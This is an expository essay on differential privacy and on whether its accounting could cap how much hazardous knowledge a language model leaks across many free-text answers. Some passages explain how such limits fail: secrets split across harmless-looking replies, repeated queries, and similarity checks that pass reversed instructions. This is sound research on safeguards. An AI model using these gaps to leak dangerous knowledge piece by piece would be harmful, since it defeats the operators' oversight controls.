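# Why free-text model answers resist the bounded sensitivity that differential privacy accounting requires

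## How sensitivity lets privacy losses be added up

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group of people without exposing any one of them. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, introduced it in 2006 under the name "indistinguishability". Michael Schroeder suggested the present name. The US Census Bureau has since used a variant of it in a public mapping tool, and software makers have used another to gather statistics from web browsers.

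A trusted curator holds a dataset with one record per person and answers analysts' queries about it. Removing names doesn't reliably protect the people in the data. Netflix once published its subscribers' viewing histories without names, and researchers identified some of the subscribers by matching the histories against a public film site. Answering only questions about large groups can also fail. If an analyst asks how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it, the difference between the two counts reveals whether X has it. The curator could refuse the second question, but the refusal may itself reveal something, and if the query language is rich enough, there may be no algorithm that can recognise such pairs of questions. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), the field's standard textbook,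 describes these failures. In the sickle cell example, the two answers reveal X's diagnosis only in combination, so checking each one separately would miss the problem. Differential privacy assigns each answer a numerical limit on how much it can reveal about any one person, and adding these limits gives a limit for all the answers together.

Anyone who runs a language model (a program that writes text in reply to questions) and wants to keep certain dangerous knowledge from its users faces a similar problem. Two hundred answers may be harmful even if a single answer is not. Ideally, the operator would count each answer against a fixed budget and stop when the budget runs out. Whether this can work for free text depends on which parts of the database guarantee make such a budget possible.

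### One record more or less

Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one record: D′ is D with one person added or removed. A mechanism M is any randomised procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output. It is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come only from the mechanism's randomness. The inequality holds regardless of where the data came from or what the reader of the output already knows. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including one particular person in the data makes no result more than about 10.5 per cent more likely. Since D and D′ can swap places, it makes no result much less likely either.

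The privacy loss of a single output o is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two datasets, ln(Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o]). It can be positive or negative, and ε bounds its absolute value.

An old survey technique illustrates privacy loss. A respondent asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question flips a coin. On tails she tells the truth. On heads she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes then says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so a "yes" carries a privacy loss of ln 3, about 1.1, and the procedure is differentially private with that ε. (Neighbouring datasets here differ in the contents of one record, not in its presence. Many authors use this variant, and switching to it from the add-or-remove version at most doubles ε.) A "yes" doesn't prove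 that her true answer is yes, but the surveyor, who knows the coin probabilities, can still estimate how common the behaviour is.

A differentially private mechanism needs randomness unless its output is constant. Suppose a mechanism without randomness gives different outputs on two datasets. If we turn one dataset into the other by changing one record at a time, the output must change at some step, and the datasets before and after that step are neighbours. Anyone who knows that the true dataset is one of those two can tell from the output which it is, and so learns the record on which they differ.

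A looser form of the definition adds a second parameter, δ:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Roughly, the privacy loss stays within ε except with probability δ, which has to be very small. Suppose a curator with 1,000 records publishes each one in full with probability 1/1,000. Each person's chance of exposure is tiny, and the procedure satisfies the looser definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, but on average one person's full record is published per run. The usual advice is therefore to keep δ far below one over the number of records. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in the journal version of their paper, call this a "lottery" philosophy and use it to explain why they measure the ratio of probabilities in the worst case. The lottery has no finite ε under the strict definition, because a published record is an output that would have been impossible without that person in the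 data.

Differential privacy protects something narrower than the word "privacy" suggests. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise the premium of a smoker it knows about. Differential privacy does not count this harm as a leak, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without his data.

### From a count to an ε

Go back to the sickle cell query. Adding or removing one patient moves the true count by at most 1, whatever the rest of the data looks like. This largest possible change is the query's sensitivity:

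Δf = max |f(D) − f(D′)|,

where the maximum runs over every neighbouring pair that could exist, not only over pairs near the dataset that the hospital happens to hold.

The hospital hides the change under noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric peak around zero with density (1/2b)·exp(−|y|/b), where b is the scale. Say that D contains 412 carriers and D′, with one more patient, 413. The hospital adds noise of scale 10 and publishes some number z. The density of z is exp(−|z − 412|/10)/20 under D and exp(−|z − 413|/10)/20 under D′, and the first divided by the second is

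exp((|z − 413| − |z − 412|)/10).

For any z the hospital might publish, the distances from z to 412 and to 413 differ by at most 1, so the ratio is between e^−0.1 and e^0.1. One noisy count therefore has ε = 0.1. In general, noise of scale Δf/ε gives ε-differential privacy.

The published figure is off by 10 on average, and by more than 30 about one time in twenty. The error does not depend on the size of the dataset, so it is a nuisance at 412 and negligible in a national census. Mr X is also fairly safe again, because the two counts that used to reveal his diagnosis now each have an error of around 10, and his record changes their difference by only 1.

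Ten such counts have a total privacy loss of ε = 1, so any sequence of ten published numbers is at most e (about 2.72) times as likely with a given patient in the data as without. Treating the ten counts as one query with ten components gives the same total. One patient might appear in all ten, so the list has sensitivity 10, and noise of scale 10 on each component gives ε = 10/10 = 1. Treating them as one query gives a smaller total when one patient can't appear in every count. If the counts are of patients in ten separate age bands, each patient falls into only one band, so the list has sensitivity 1 and the same noise gives ε = 1/10 = 0.1 for all ten answers.

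Sums are harder when the values have no upper limit, because one record can then change the total by any amount. If an employer publishes its total wage bill, for example, a new record could add any salary, so no fixed scale of Laplace noise is enough. The standard fix is clipping, in which the employer sets a cap, say 200,000 euros, and counts any higher salary as 200,000. Dwork and colleagues note that if no record contributes more than a given bound to a sum, the sum's sensitivity is at most that bound. With this cap, ε = 0.1 therefore requires noise of scale 2 million euros, which is an error of about 200 euros per employee across 10,000 employees.

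Clipping makes the published sum too low on average, because a director who earns 900,000 euros is counted as earning 200,000. A lower cap reduces the noise but increases this distortion. The employer also has to choose the cap without looking at the payroll, because a cap set at the highest salary would reveal that salary. These drawbacks are tolerable because salaries are numbers, and it is clear what it means to reduce one while leaving the rest of the calculation alone. Clipping is harder to apply to free text because it is much less clear what it would mean to clip a paragraph.

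Over many queries, the caps on privacy loss are what add up, rather than the sensitivities. The curator uses each query's sensitivity to decide how much noise to add, and only the resulting cap goes into the total. The count has sensitivity 1 and the clipped sum has sensitivity 200,000, but with the noise chosen above each has ε = 0.1, so publishing both gives a total of 0.2. Sensitivities can also be summed when every query gets the same noise, as with the ten counts. But the survey respondent with her coin never computed a sensitivity, and her ln 3 still adds to other people's epsilons in the same way.

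### Why the caps add

Suppose an analyst gets an answer a₁ from a mechanism with cap ε₁ and uses it to choose a second mechanism, with cap ε₂, which returns a₂. The probability of seeing both answers is the probability of a₁ times the probability of a₂ given a₁. Between D and D′, the first probability differs by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so their product differs by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). Taking logarithms shows that the total privacy loss is at most ε₁+ε₂. Dwork and Roth call this kind of composition "automatic" because the curator does nothing special to get it.

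In the second step, the analyst has already read a₁ and used it to choose the query. The cap ε₂ still applies because it holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, every output and anything the analyst might already know, including a₁. Each mechanism must use fresh randomness.

Suppose the secret is a six-digit code. One answer is a random six-digit number, and another is the code with that number added digit by digit, without carrying. Each answer alone looks like six random digits, but together they give the code exactly. A measure of leakage that always assumed the reader had seen no other answers would score each at zero, for a total of zero, even though the whole code had leaked. Differential privacy instead requires the cap on the later answer to hold for a reader who already has the earlier one. The later answer reveals the code to that reader, so no finite cap exists.

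Adding the caps like this is basic composition: k answers with a cap of ε each have a total cap of kε. At ε = 0.1, a hundred queries cost 10. This is a weak guarantee, since e^10 is about 22,000. For the strict definition it is nevertheless the best general bound one can prove, as Smith (2025), in *Lecture 10*, of a course on privacy in statistics, points out (Adam Smith is one of the four people behind the 2006 paper). Allowing a small δ gives something better. Under advanced composition, k queries of ε each are together (ε′, δ′)-differentially private with

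ε′ = ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For 100 queries at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶ the two terms are 5.26 and 1.05, about 6.3 in total.

The saving arises because losses partly cancel. Each answer's loss lies between −0.1 and +0.1, and Dwork and Roth show that its expected value is at most ε(e^ε − 1), here about 0.0105, so the expected total over a hundred answers is at most 1.05. The remaining 5.26 is an allowance for chance variation, large enough that the total exceeds 6.3 with probability at most one in a million. This allowance grows with the square root of the number of queries. The proof can bound the variation only because every loss stays within a known range. For ten counts the formula gives about 1.77, which is worse than the plain sum of 1. At these settings it beats the plain sum only from about 35 queries.

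Composition also works across datasets whose owners don't know about each other. Dwork and Roth imagine a man whose data end up in 10,000 databases over his lifetime. To keep his total privacy loss below 1, except with probability e^−32, it is enough for each database to have an ε of at most 1/801. Under basic composition, the limit would be 1/10,000.

This accounting requires knowing the caps in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) pointed out a generally overlooked limitation of the known composition theorems. They let an analyst choose each query in light of earlier answers, but they required the number of queries and the parameters of each one to be fixed at the start. Dwork and colleagues give a more flexible rule for the strict definition. The analyst declares an ε with each query, and the curator stops answering when the next one would take the sum past a total fixed at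 the outset, called the budget. Each query's ε must still be set before the query is answered. The decision to stop depends only on the declared ε values, which the analyst can also add up, so it reveals nothing about the data. By contrast, the refusals of the curator who was watching for suspicious pairs could reveal something about the data.

A related result, called post-processing, is that nothing anyone does with a differentially private output, such as rounding it, plotting it or combining it with other files, can raise its ε, provided that they do not go back to the data. This holds because any event in the processed result corresponds to some set of original outputs, and the differential privacy inequality already holds for every such set. The curator therefore does not need to guess how skilled readers are at analysing the output.

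### Outputs that are not numbers

Laplace noise only makes sense for numbers, and nobody can add 3.7 to a word. The exponential mechanism, which Dwork and colleagues credit to a 2007 paper by McSherry and Kunal Talwar, gets round this by randomising the choice of output. The curator draws up a list of candidate outputs without looking at the data and gives each candidate r a score u(D, r) that depends on the data. The sensitivity Δu is the most that one record can change the score of any candidate. The mechanism then picks r with probability proportional to

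exp(ε·u(D, r) / (2Δu)).

A clinic that wants to name its most common diagnosis can score each diagnosis by the number of patients who have it, so that Δu = 1. Suppose that 30 patients have influenza, 20 have asthma and none has measles. At ε = 1 the mechanism names influenza more than 99 per cent of the time. At ε = 0.1 it names influenza about 55 per cent of the time and measles about 12 per cent of the time. One additional patient changes each weight, and the total of the weights, by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The probability of naming a diagnosis is its weight divided by the total, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which is why the formula contains a 2. Although the output is a word, the cap on its privacy loss is added to the same sum as the caps for the counts.

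In *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) extend the method to an abstract game about language. A program sees example strings from an unknown language, one at a time, and from some point on must produce only new valid strings. A language here is just a set of strings, and the protected records are the examples. They prove that an ε-differentially private program can do this for any countable list of candidate languages, with ε covering the entire stream of outputs. For the harder task of naming the language, when the examples are drawn at random, their program uses the exponential mechanism, with scores that one example can change only slightly. For some lists of k languages, the private generator needs on the order of k/ε examples, while a non-private one needs only one.

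The exponential mechanism can choose among texts, but the number of possible texts is a concern. Dwork and Roth show that the chosen candidate's score is unlikely to fall short of the best by much more than (2Δu/ε)·ln|R|, where Δu is the most one record can change a score and |R| is the number of candidates. If one record changes a score by at most one point and ε = 0.1, this is about 22 points for three diagnoses and about 21,600 points for all hundred-word texts over a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The mechanism may do better than its guarantee, but with a few thousand records the guarantee for such texts is uninformative, and sampling from so many candidates may not be feasible.

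### What a hazard budget would have to match

Hazard leakage means how much an answer helps its reader towards knowledge judged too dangerous to provide. Tracking it on the kind of ledger described here would require a cap on the leakage of each answer, with three properties.

The operator must know the sensitivity in advance so that they can calculate the privacy loss from an answer before giving it and without consulting the private data. Otherwise, the calculated loss and the eventual refusal to answer when the privacy budget runs out can reveal information about that data.

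The cap has to hold for every questioner, whatever they already know and whatever else they can look up. A cap that holds for a typical member of the public may fail for someone who already knows five of the six digits.

The measure of privacy loss must also be additive, so that the caps on single answers sum to a cap on the total loss from all the answers the questioner has received. Differential privacy has this property almost automatically, because the loss is the logarithm of a ratio and the cap on each answer holds for any questioner, including one who has read the earlier answers. Dwork and colleagues remark that many natural definitions of privacy do not compose, and in the six-digit code example, two answers that each scored zero were enough to reveal the whole code.

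## What a hazard budget would protect, and what counts as a neighbour

To calculate a query's sensitivity, we must first define which datasets are neighbours. For a hospital this is easy, because it needs to protect patients and each patient is a row in a table. Text allows more definitions. *InvisibleInk* (2025) sets out several for a model that writes its answer from a set of sensitive documents, including one where the neighbouring set has an empty text in place of one document. In each case, the neighbours differ in one identifiable item that belongs to somebody.

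A hazard budget is supposed to keep a piece of knowledge from the questioner, and that knowledge isn't a single row that someone could remove from a dataset. The model may have learned it from many documents, or inferred it from several documents, none of which states it. Differential privacy requires that an answer be at most e^ε times as likely in one situation as in another. For a hazard budget, it is an open question which two situations to compare, and the choice determines what the budget protects.

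### Dalenius's goal

An obvious choice is to compare a questioner who has access to the model with one who doesn't. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the equivalent for databases, writing that access to a statistical database should not enable anyone to learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without it. The same standard, with "the hazard" in place of "an individual", is what one would want from a model that doesn't reveal dangerous knowledge.

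*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that no useful database can meet this goal if its readers may also know things from elsewhere. In the paper's example, exact heights are sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman learns little about her height from that remark alone, but can combine it with the published average to get her exact height. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) points out that this works even if Terry Gross is not in the database.

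The proof generalises the example. Readers get useful information w from the database, for instance a table of counts, and y is the secret. Readers can't predict w beforehand, or they would have no reason to consult the database. Suppose an informant knows the whole database. He uses w to compute a string of random-looking digits r, adds r to the secret digit by digit without carrying, and gives readers the result, z. If the secret is the code 482913 and r is 730264, then z is 112177. On its own z is worthless, because every six-digit code is equally consistent with it. A reader who also consults the database learns w, computes r and subtracts it from z in the same way to recover the secret. This resembles the masked code in the discussion of composition, except that only one half now comes from the database, and nobody would think of protecting that half.

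Noise in the published answers doesn't prevent this. Dwork and Naor use a fuzzy extractor, which produces the same r from any two sufficiently close versions of w, so the informant and the reader get the same digits even though they saw different noisy tables. A reader who has z and access to the database is then more likely to find the secret than one who has only z, by at least 1 minus the sum of four terms. These are the chance that the database contains no secret of the right length, the chance of finding the secret without side information, a small imperfection in r, and 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the secret in bits. For a six-digit code ℓ is about 20, so the last term is about one in a million. In the simplest case, where the reader learns w exactly, the proof requires w to contain at least 3ℓ bits of unpredictability, about 60 for the code, plus a margin.

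The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every reader, but it doesn't show that ordinary readers extract secrets from ordinary databases. Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived", and an informant who knows the code could reveal it directly. They locate the obstacle in "usefulness itself", since a database that returned only random digits would be immune.

Cryptographers routinely meet a goal much like Dalenius's, since an eavesdropper learns nothing about the contents of a well-encrypted message. This works because only the intended recipient has the key. In data analysis, as Dwork (2011) puts it, the analyst and the adversary are the same party, so no key can separate them. A model that answers the public has the same problem, because the person its answer should help and the person who should learn nothing from it may be the same person asking a single question.

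### Facts about a record and general facts

Differential privacy avoids the impossibility result by limiting only the difference that one person's record makes to the output. Terry Gross's height is still disclosed, but this happens whether or not she is in the database, so it does not count as a privacy loss to her under this definition. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the term posterior-to-posterior for the comparison between what a reader would conclude from a release computed with a person's record and what the reader would conclude from one computed without it. This comparison does not consider what the reader believed before seeing any release.

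The standard example is a smoker whose insurance premium rises because of a study's finding about smoking. Dwork calls her Mary and observes that the finding also helps her, because she enters a programme to stop smoking. Dwork and Roth describe the aim as learning useful things about a population while learning nothing about any individual in it, so the definition of differential privacy is designed to allow general conclusions.

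A hazardous fact, such as how a dangerous substance behaves, is a general fact, so a study of it would reach the same conclusion with any one person's record removed. Ordinary differential privacy therefore permits the disclosure that a hazard budget would forbid. To be useful here, the accounting must compare a different pair of situations, and that pair has to support caps that the operator knows in advance, that hold for every questioner and that can be added together.

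### With and without one document

The closest analogue to a patient is a training document. Two training sets are neighbours if they differ only in whether they contain a given document. The output is the trained model.

Engineers already train models with this guarantee. Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are numbers, in many small steps, each computed from a batch of examples. To make training private, engineers limit how much any one example can contribute to a step and then add noise. This limit is a form of clipping, which works here because each contribution is a list of numbers. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, entirely in this way. The technical report *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) gives the guarantee as ε of at most 2 with a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰, where one record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words).

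This kind of guarantee has every property on the list. The engineers fix ε before training begins, and the guarantee holds no matter who asks the questions. Since answers are post-processing of the trained model, the same ε applies to one answer or a million, and the operator doesn't need to track privacy loss across answers.

The guarantee fails because the same fact can appear in many documents. If a fact appears in 1,000 training documents, each with an ε of 0.1, removing one of them changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.1. Removing all 1,000 changes it by a factor of at most e^(1,000 × 0.1) = e^100, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, so the bound on the privacy loss is 100.

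Say the fact is the six-digit code, and that a model trained on none of the documents would produce it only by luck, one time in a million. One in a million multiplied by 10⁴³ is far above 1, and since no probability can exceed 1, the bound allows the model to produce the code practically every time. It becomes useless long before the thousandth document:

| Documents containing the code | Bound on total privacy loss | Highest chance of the code that the bound allows |
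|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 in a million |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 in a million |
| 100 | 10 | about 2.2 per cent |
| 139 or more | 13.9 or more | practically certain |

At VaultGemma's ε, much less repetition is enough. One sequence can raise the probability of an answer by a factor of about e², or 7.4, and seven sequences can raise it by e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The team gave different weights to sources of different quality, so a single document could enter the training mixture up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. Each copy counts as a separate record, so if one document containing the code entered seven times, the bound would no longer limit the probability of the answer.

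Dwork and Naor anticipated this for groups of people. A group of c participants gets a bound of e^(εc), which may be tolerable when c is small, but they expect it "to disintegrate with increasing group size", because the database exists to disclose facts about large groups. Sinha and McKenna (2025) make the same distinction for text in *VaultGemma*, the blog post announcing the model. The model essentially does not learn a fact if information about it occurs in only one sequence, but it can generally provide the fact if many sequences contain it.

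Even when the bound excludes nothing, however, the noise may still keep a fact out of the model's answers. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) describes training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on invented facts such as the capital of a fictional place. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass through the data, for 15 passes. Without noise, the version of GPT-2 that had already learned ordinary English recalled facts that occurred once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 occurrences per pass. At ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts at any frequency tested, even though the bound for a group of 60 copies at ε = 13 is 780, which excludes nothing.

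That result comes from one small model and five facts at each frequency, so an operator could not use it as a guarantee in a budget. It also shows that the noise in private training blocks rare facts, harmful or harmless, and lets through those the training data repeat most often. Lowering each document's ε to 0.001 would bring the total for a thousand documents down to 1, but to choose that figure engineers would have to know how many documents carry the fact, including paraphrases and documents from which the model could infer it. Google's model already performs about as well on standard benchmarks as non-private models from five years earlier.

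### With and without a whole field

A thousand documents on one field of knowledge could be counted as one record instead of a thousand. The neighbours are then a model trained on everything and a model trained on everything except that field. With beekeeping as a harmless stand-in, a cap of ε = 0.1 means that no answer is more than about 10.5 per cent more likely from the deployed model than from the model trained without beekeeping. The number of books that repeat a fact about bees doesn't matter, because the comparison model was trained on none of them.

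A cap this tight also makes the model useless to beekeepers, who would get almost nothing from it that a model ignorant of beekeeping could not have told them. That would be absurd for beekeeping, but it is the purpose of the cap when a field is judged too dangerous to provide. Hazard budgets differ most from database privacy budgets in this respect, because the operator wants the general facts of one field to be missing.

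The difficulty is then deciding where the field ends. Beekeeping shares material with botany, carpentry and the chemistry of sugar. If the engineers leave out too little, the comparison model can work out the protected fact from what remains, and the deployed model may then state it without counting against the budget, because both models would. If they leave out too much, ordinary botany counts against the budget. In a database, the rows settle such questions, but Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, which is about protecting what users type into a chatbot, that language has no universal unit for sensitive information and that what is sensitive in one setting may pass unnoticed in another.

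This pair meets the other requirements fairly well. Caps on successive answers add up, for the same reason as in a database. An operator who has built the comparison model (called a reference model in the literature on such bounds) can calculate the ratio for a proposed answer before sending it, and the ratio does not depend on the reader. But the ratio limits only what the field contributes to the answer, and the reader may learn more than that. If both models would give the average height of Lithuanian women, that answer uses none of the budget, even when the person who asked needs only this number to complete some dangerous knowledge.

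### Two worlds in which the fact differs

The two worlds can also differ only in the fact itself. For example, the code is 482913 in one world and 170655 in the other, or the right answer to a four-option question is B in one and C in the other. An answer satisfies a cap of ε if it is at most e^ε times as likely in either world as in the other. The ln 3 for the survey respondent with her coin is a bound of this kind, comparing a world where her true answer is yes with one where it is no.

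Repetition causes no problem here, because all thousand documents contain whichever code is true in their world. By Bayes's rule, the cap also means that one answer can change the reader's odds on one code against another by a factor of at most e^ε. A reader who starts at 25 per cent on each of four options can reach at most 27 per cent on any of them after one answer with ε = 0.1, and at most 48 per cent after ten such answers. The caps add, and an operator can set them in advance by randomising the answers, as the respondent does.

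The weak point is the assumption that nothing else differs between the two worlds. Suppose the owner of the safe took the first three digits of the code from his house number. The model will give his address in either world, so that answer has a cap of zero, yet a questioner who knows this learns half the code from it, as in the height example. Privacy definitions built around named secrets, such as Pufferfish, handle this by having users state which prior beliefs the guarantee covers, and the cap then holds only for readers with those beliefs.

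For a code this may be acceptable, because very little in the world depends on the code of one safe. Much more depends on a general fact such as the boiling point of water. In a world where water boiled at 60 degrees, pasta and everything else that people boil would cook differently. A model that answers cookery questions correctly would give different answers in the two worlds, so those answers would all count against the budget, and ordinary cookery questions would exhaust it. The alternative is to define the second world so that only the sentence about the boiling point changes. Cookery answers then use none of the budget, but a reader can work out the boiling point from them. Instructions raise a further problem because a method for making something has no obvious list of alternatives, whereas a code has 999,999.

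### The questioner before and after the answer

A hazard budget would keep Dalenius's comparison but let the questioner learn a little from an answer, up to a cap. This comparison measures the right thing for hazards. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) uses it to assess language models, and defines a model's marginal risk as the difference between what a questioner can answer before and after consulting it.

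Even with a tolerance, no cap low enough to be useful holds for every questioner. Dwork and Naor proved that side information can make the gain close to the whole secret. The operator also can't know the cap in advance without knowing what the questioner already believes. If the operator tracks one questioner's beliefs from answer to answer, the gains add up, because each gain starts where the previous one stopped. But the sum of caps calculated separately, each for a reader who has seen nothing else, doesn't limit the total gain, as the masked code showed.

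### Whether a limit on added risk is enough

A defender of hazard budgets can reply that this asks for too much. Differential privacy succeeded by giving up on absolute secrecy. In 2006, Dwork restated its goal as ensuring that taking part in a database does not substantially increase the risk to a person's privacy. A hazard budget could be equally modest. The operator should have to account only for the risk the model adds to what libraries, search engines and knowledgeable friends already create.

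Limiting only the added risk answers the common complaint that a budget is pointless when the knowledge is already in print somewhere. This works for databases because one person's record is a tiny part of the data and a study without it is almost as useful, so a small limit on added risk barely reduces the study's usefulness. But with hazards, the addition is the knowledge that made the answer worth asking for, so a small limit would remove much of the answer's usefulness.

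The four pairs also differ in whether they can express added risk. The comparison with and without one document can, but it limits only the risk from that document, and a thousand small additions may together reveal the whole fact. The two-worlds comparison can't, because revealing a safe's code uses as much of the budget when the code is painted on the door as when nobody has seen it.

The ratio from comparing models with and without a field can measure what the deployed model adds to public knowledge, if engineers choose the comparison model carefully. If that model has never read about beekeeping, every fact about bees counts as an addition, including those in any public library. The comparison model therefore needs to have read the library and lack only what is hard to find. Someone has to decide what counts as easy to find, and revise that decision as more material becomes public.

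Comparing a questioner before and after the answer is the most direct way to express added risk, but it doesn't avoid Dwork and Naor's result. They already show that the difference between a reader with access and a reader without it can be large. A limit on that difference can only hold for a specified class of questioners, such as those with no training in the field. The operator can therefore have a cap that holds for everyone but doesn't count the disclosure of Terry Gross's height, or one that counts it but covers only the questioners whose prior knowledge the operator has described.

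## The argument that one free-text answer has no useful worst-case bound

Once the operator has chosen which two situations to compare, they still need a limit, known before the model replies, on how much each answer can give away. A hospital has such a limit for a count because one patient changes the count by at most 1. There are five reasons to think that a paragraph of free text has no such limit, or no useful one, though two of them are wrong as stated. A single reply can contain the whole secret. No measure of the difference between two texts tracks how hazardous they are. What a reply gives away depends on what its reader already knows. Noise spoils prose for honest users and averages out when someone asks repeatedly. Checking the wording of a reply doesn't limit what it conveys.

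### One reply can hold the whole secret

If someone asks a model for the code to a safe and it replies "482913", the reply reveals the whole code. If the model always tells the truth, the privacy loss is infinite, because the model gives this reply with probability 1 when 482913 is the code and probability 0 when it is not.

The obvious repair is to limit the length of replies. A reply can distinguish between at most as many possibilities as there are different replies. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2^17), a token carries at most 17 bits and a 100-token reply at most 1,700. This cap has all the properties that a hazard budget needs, because the operator knows it in advance, it holds for every reader, and the caps on several replies add up.

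The cap of 1,700 bits on a 100-token reply is also too loose to be useful. The answer to a four-option question holds 2 bits, and a six-digit code holds about 20, because 2^20 is about a million. The cap would therefore allow a single reply to contain 85 different codes. Most strings of 100 tokens are gibberish that no model would write, but even a tenth of the capacity, 170 bits, would be enough for eight codes.

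Even a one-token reply could narrow a million possible codes down to about eight. A limit becomes useful when the model can only answer yes or no, but then its answers are no longer free text. Whatever someone asks, ten such replies raise their chance of naming a randomly chosen code from one in a million to at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1 per cent. This limit covers only the average case, because someone who happens to ask "Is it 482913?" and hears "yes" has learned all 20 bits of the code from one reply.

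Any reply long enough to help an honest user is therefore long enough to contain the secret. But length limits only how much information a reply could carry, while privacy loss depends on how much the reply's probability changes with the secret. If a 100-token bread recipe is equally likely whatever the code to a safe is, it has zero privacy loss with respect to the code, even though a reply of that length can carry up to 1,700 bits. This does not settle whether some other kind of cap could work.

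### Close in wording, far apart in hazard

The sensitivity of a count is a distance between two numbers. The equivalent for text would be a distance between two replies, defined so that replies close together always differ little in hazard.

The most common distance for text relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes so that related texts get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists, and a score of 1 means that they point the same way. Many software tools use a cut-off on this score to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a tool that was supposed to flag rewrites that changed the meaning of an instruction, which it did by flagging any that scored below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them, because all scored between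 0.832 and 0.9997. One rewrite changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, and scored 0.9608.

A better cut-off would not have helped much, because 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the middle of the same range. Even when Frias tuned the cut-off on the test texts themselves, the tool's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of rewrite, was at most 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The tool did worst when a rewrite weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity or unit, although one changed quantity can ruin a recipe.

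This happens because reversing an instruction usually takes one word, while restating it faithfully can change almost all of them. In Frias's texts, a typical reversal had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a full restatement had about 0.06. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two sentences about Fulbright grants that differ only in whether funding "may" or "may very well" be available. Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

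Frias worked alone with small sets of texts. Some embedding programs did better than the one in the audited tool. When reversals and paraphrases had equal word overlap with the original, the best two of nine set-ups ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79 to 90 per cent of the time. Better distance measures are therefore possible, but a worst-case bound would need one that never ranks a reversal above a paraphrase.

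The strongest objection is that a bound doesn't need a distance between texts. The exponential mechanism, which picks at random from a list of candidate outputs in proportion to a weighted score, needs only a score that changes by a limited amount between the two situations. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) describes how this works for language models, which already score every possible next token and sample according to those scores. The raw scores have no upper limit, so their sensitivity is infinite, like that of the wage bill with no cap on salaries. Engineers therefore clip the scores to a fixed range, just as they would cap salaries, and each token then has a finite ε.

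This objection succeeds against the premise as stated. But the clipped score measures how well a token continues the text, not how hazardous the reply is. Clipping it limits how much the output depends on the model's input, which is what someone needs when the secret is in a private document. For hazard leakage, the score would have to measure how much a reply helps its reader towards the protected knowledge. Any classifier that outputs a number between 0 and 1 has a limited range, but it is difficult to prove that a reply with a score of 0.1 never helps anyone more than the score implies.

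A score can easily seem sound on the texts used to fit it. One of Frias's attempted repairs, a rule that combined cosine similarity with word overlap, was right 75 per cent of the time on those texts but 53 per cent of the time on texts from a separate writing session. Current methods lack a hazard score with a proven bound, but the premise doesn't show that nobody can develop one.

### Two harmless halves

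Let S be a secret bit that is 1 if the safe is upstairs and 0 if it is downstairs. Let A be a fair coin flip, also 0 or 1. Let B = S xor A, where xor (exclusive or) gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. This operation can be undone, since S = A xor B.

| S (the secret) | A (the coin) | B = S xor A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether S is 0 or 1, A and B are each 1 half the time, so someone who sees only one of them learns nothing about the safe. Someone who sees both knows where it is. How much B reveals therefore depends on whether the reader has already seen A, and no single number describes its leakage in both cases.

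Ordinary text can split a secret in this way without anyone intending it. Suppose one reply gives the owner's code as the year the town hall opened followed by 17, and another, answering a question about local history, gives that year as 1842. The date is harmless to almost everyone, but anyone who has read the first reply can use it to work out the code, 184217.

The same problem appears in Glukhov and colleagues' rule for adding up expected leakage over several answers. The total is at most the number of answers times the cap on each, plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another once the secret is fixed. With the split secret, each answer leaks nothing, but the extra term is one bit because A determines B once S is fixed.

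Differential privacy treats the split secret like the masked code. A reader who already knows A can work out S from B, so releasing B has no finite ε. Suppose the operator instead reports B correctly with probability 3/4 and reverses it otherwise. For a reader who knows A, the report is three times as likely under one value of S as under the other, which gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. That reader goes from 50 to 75 per cent sure of where the safe is. A reader who doesn't know A still learns nothing, but the operator records a privacy loss of ln 3 for both.

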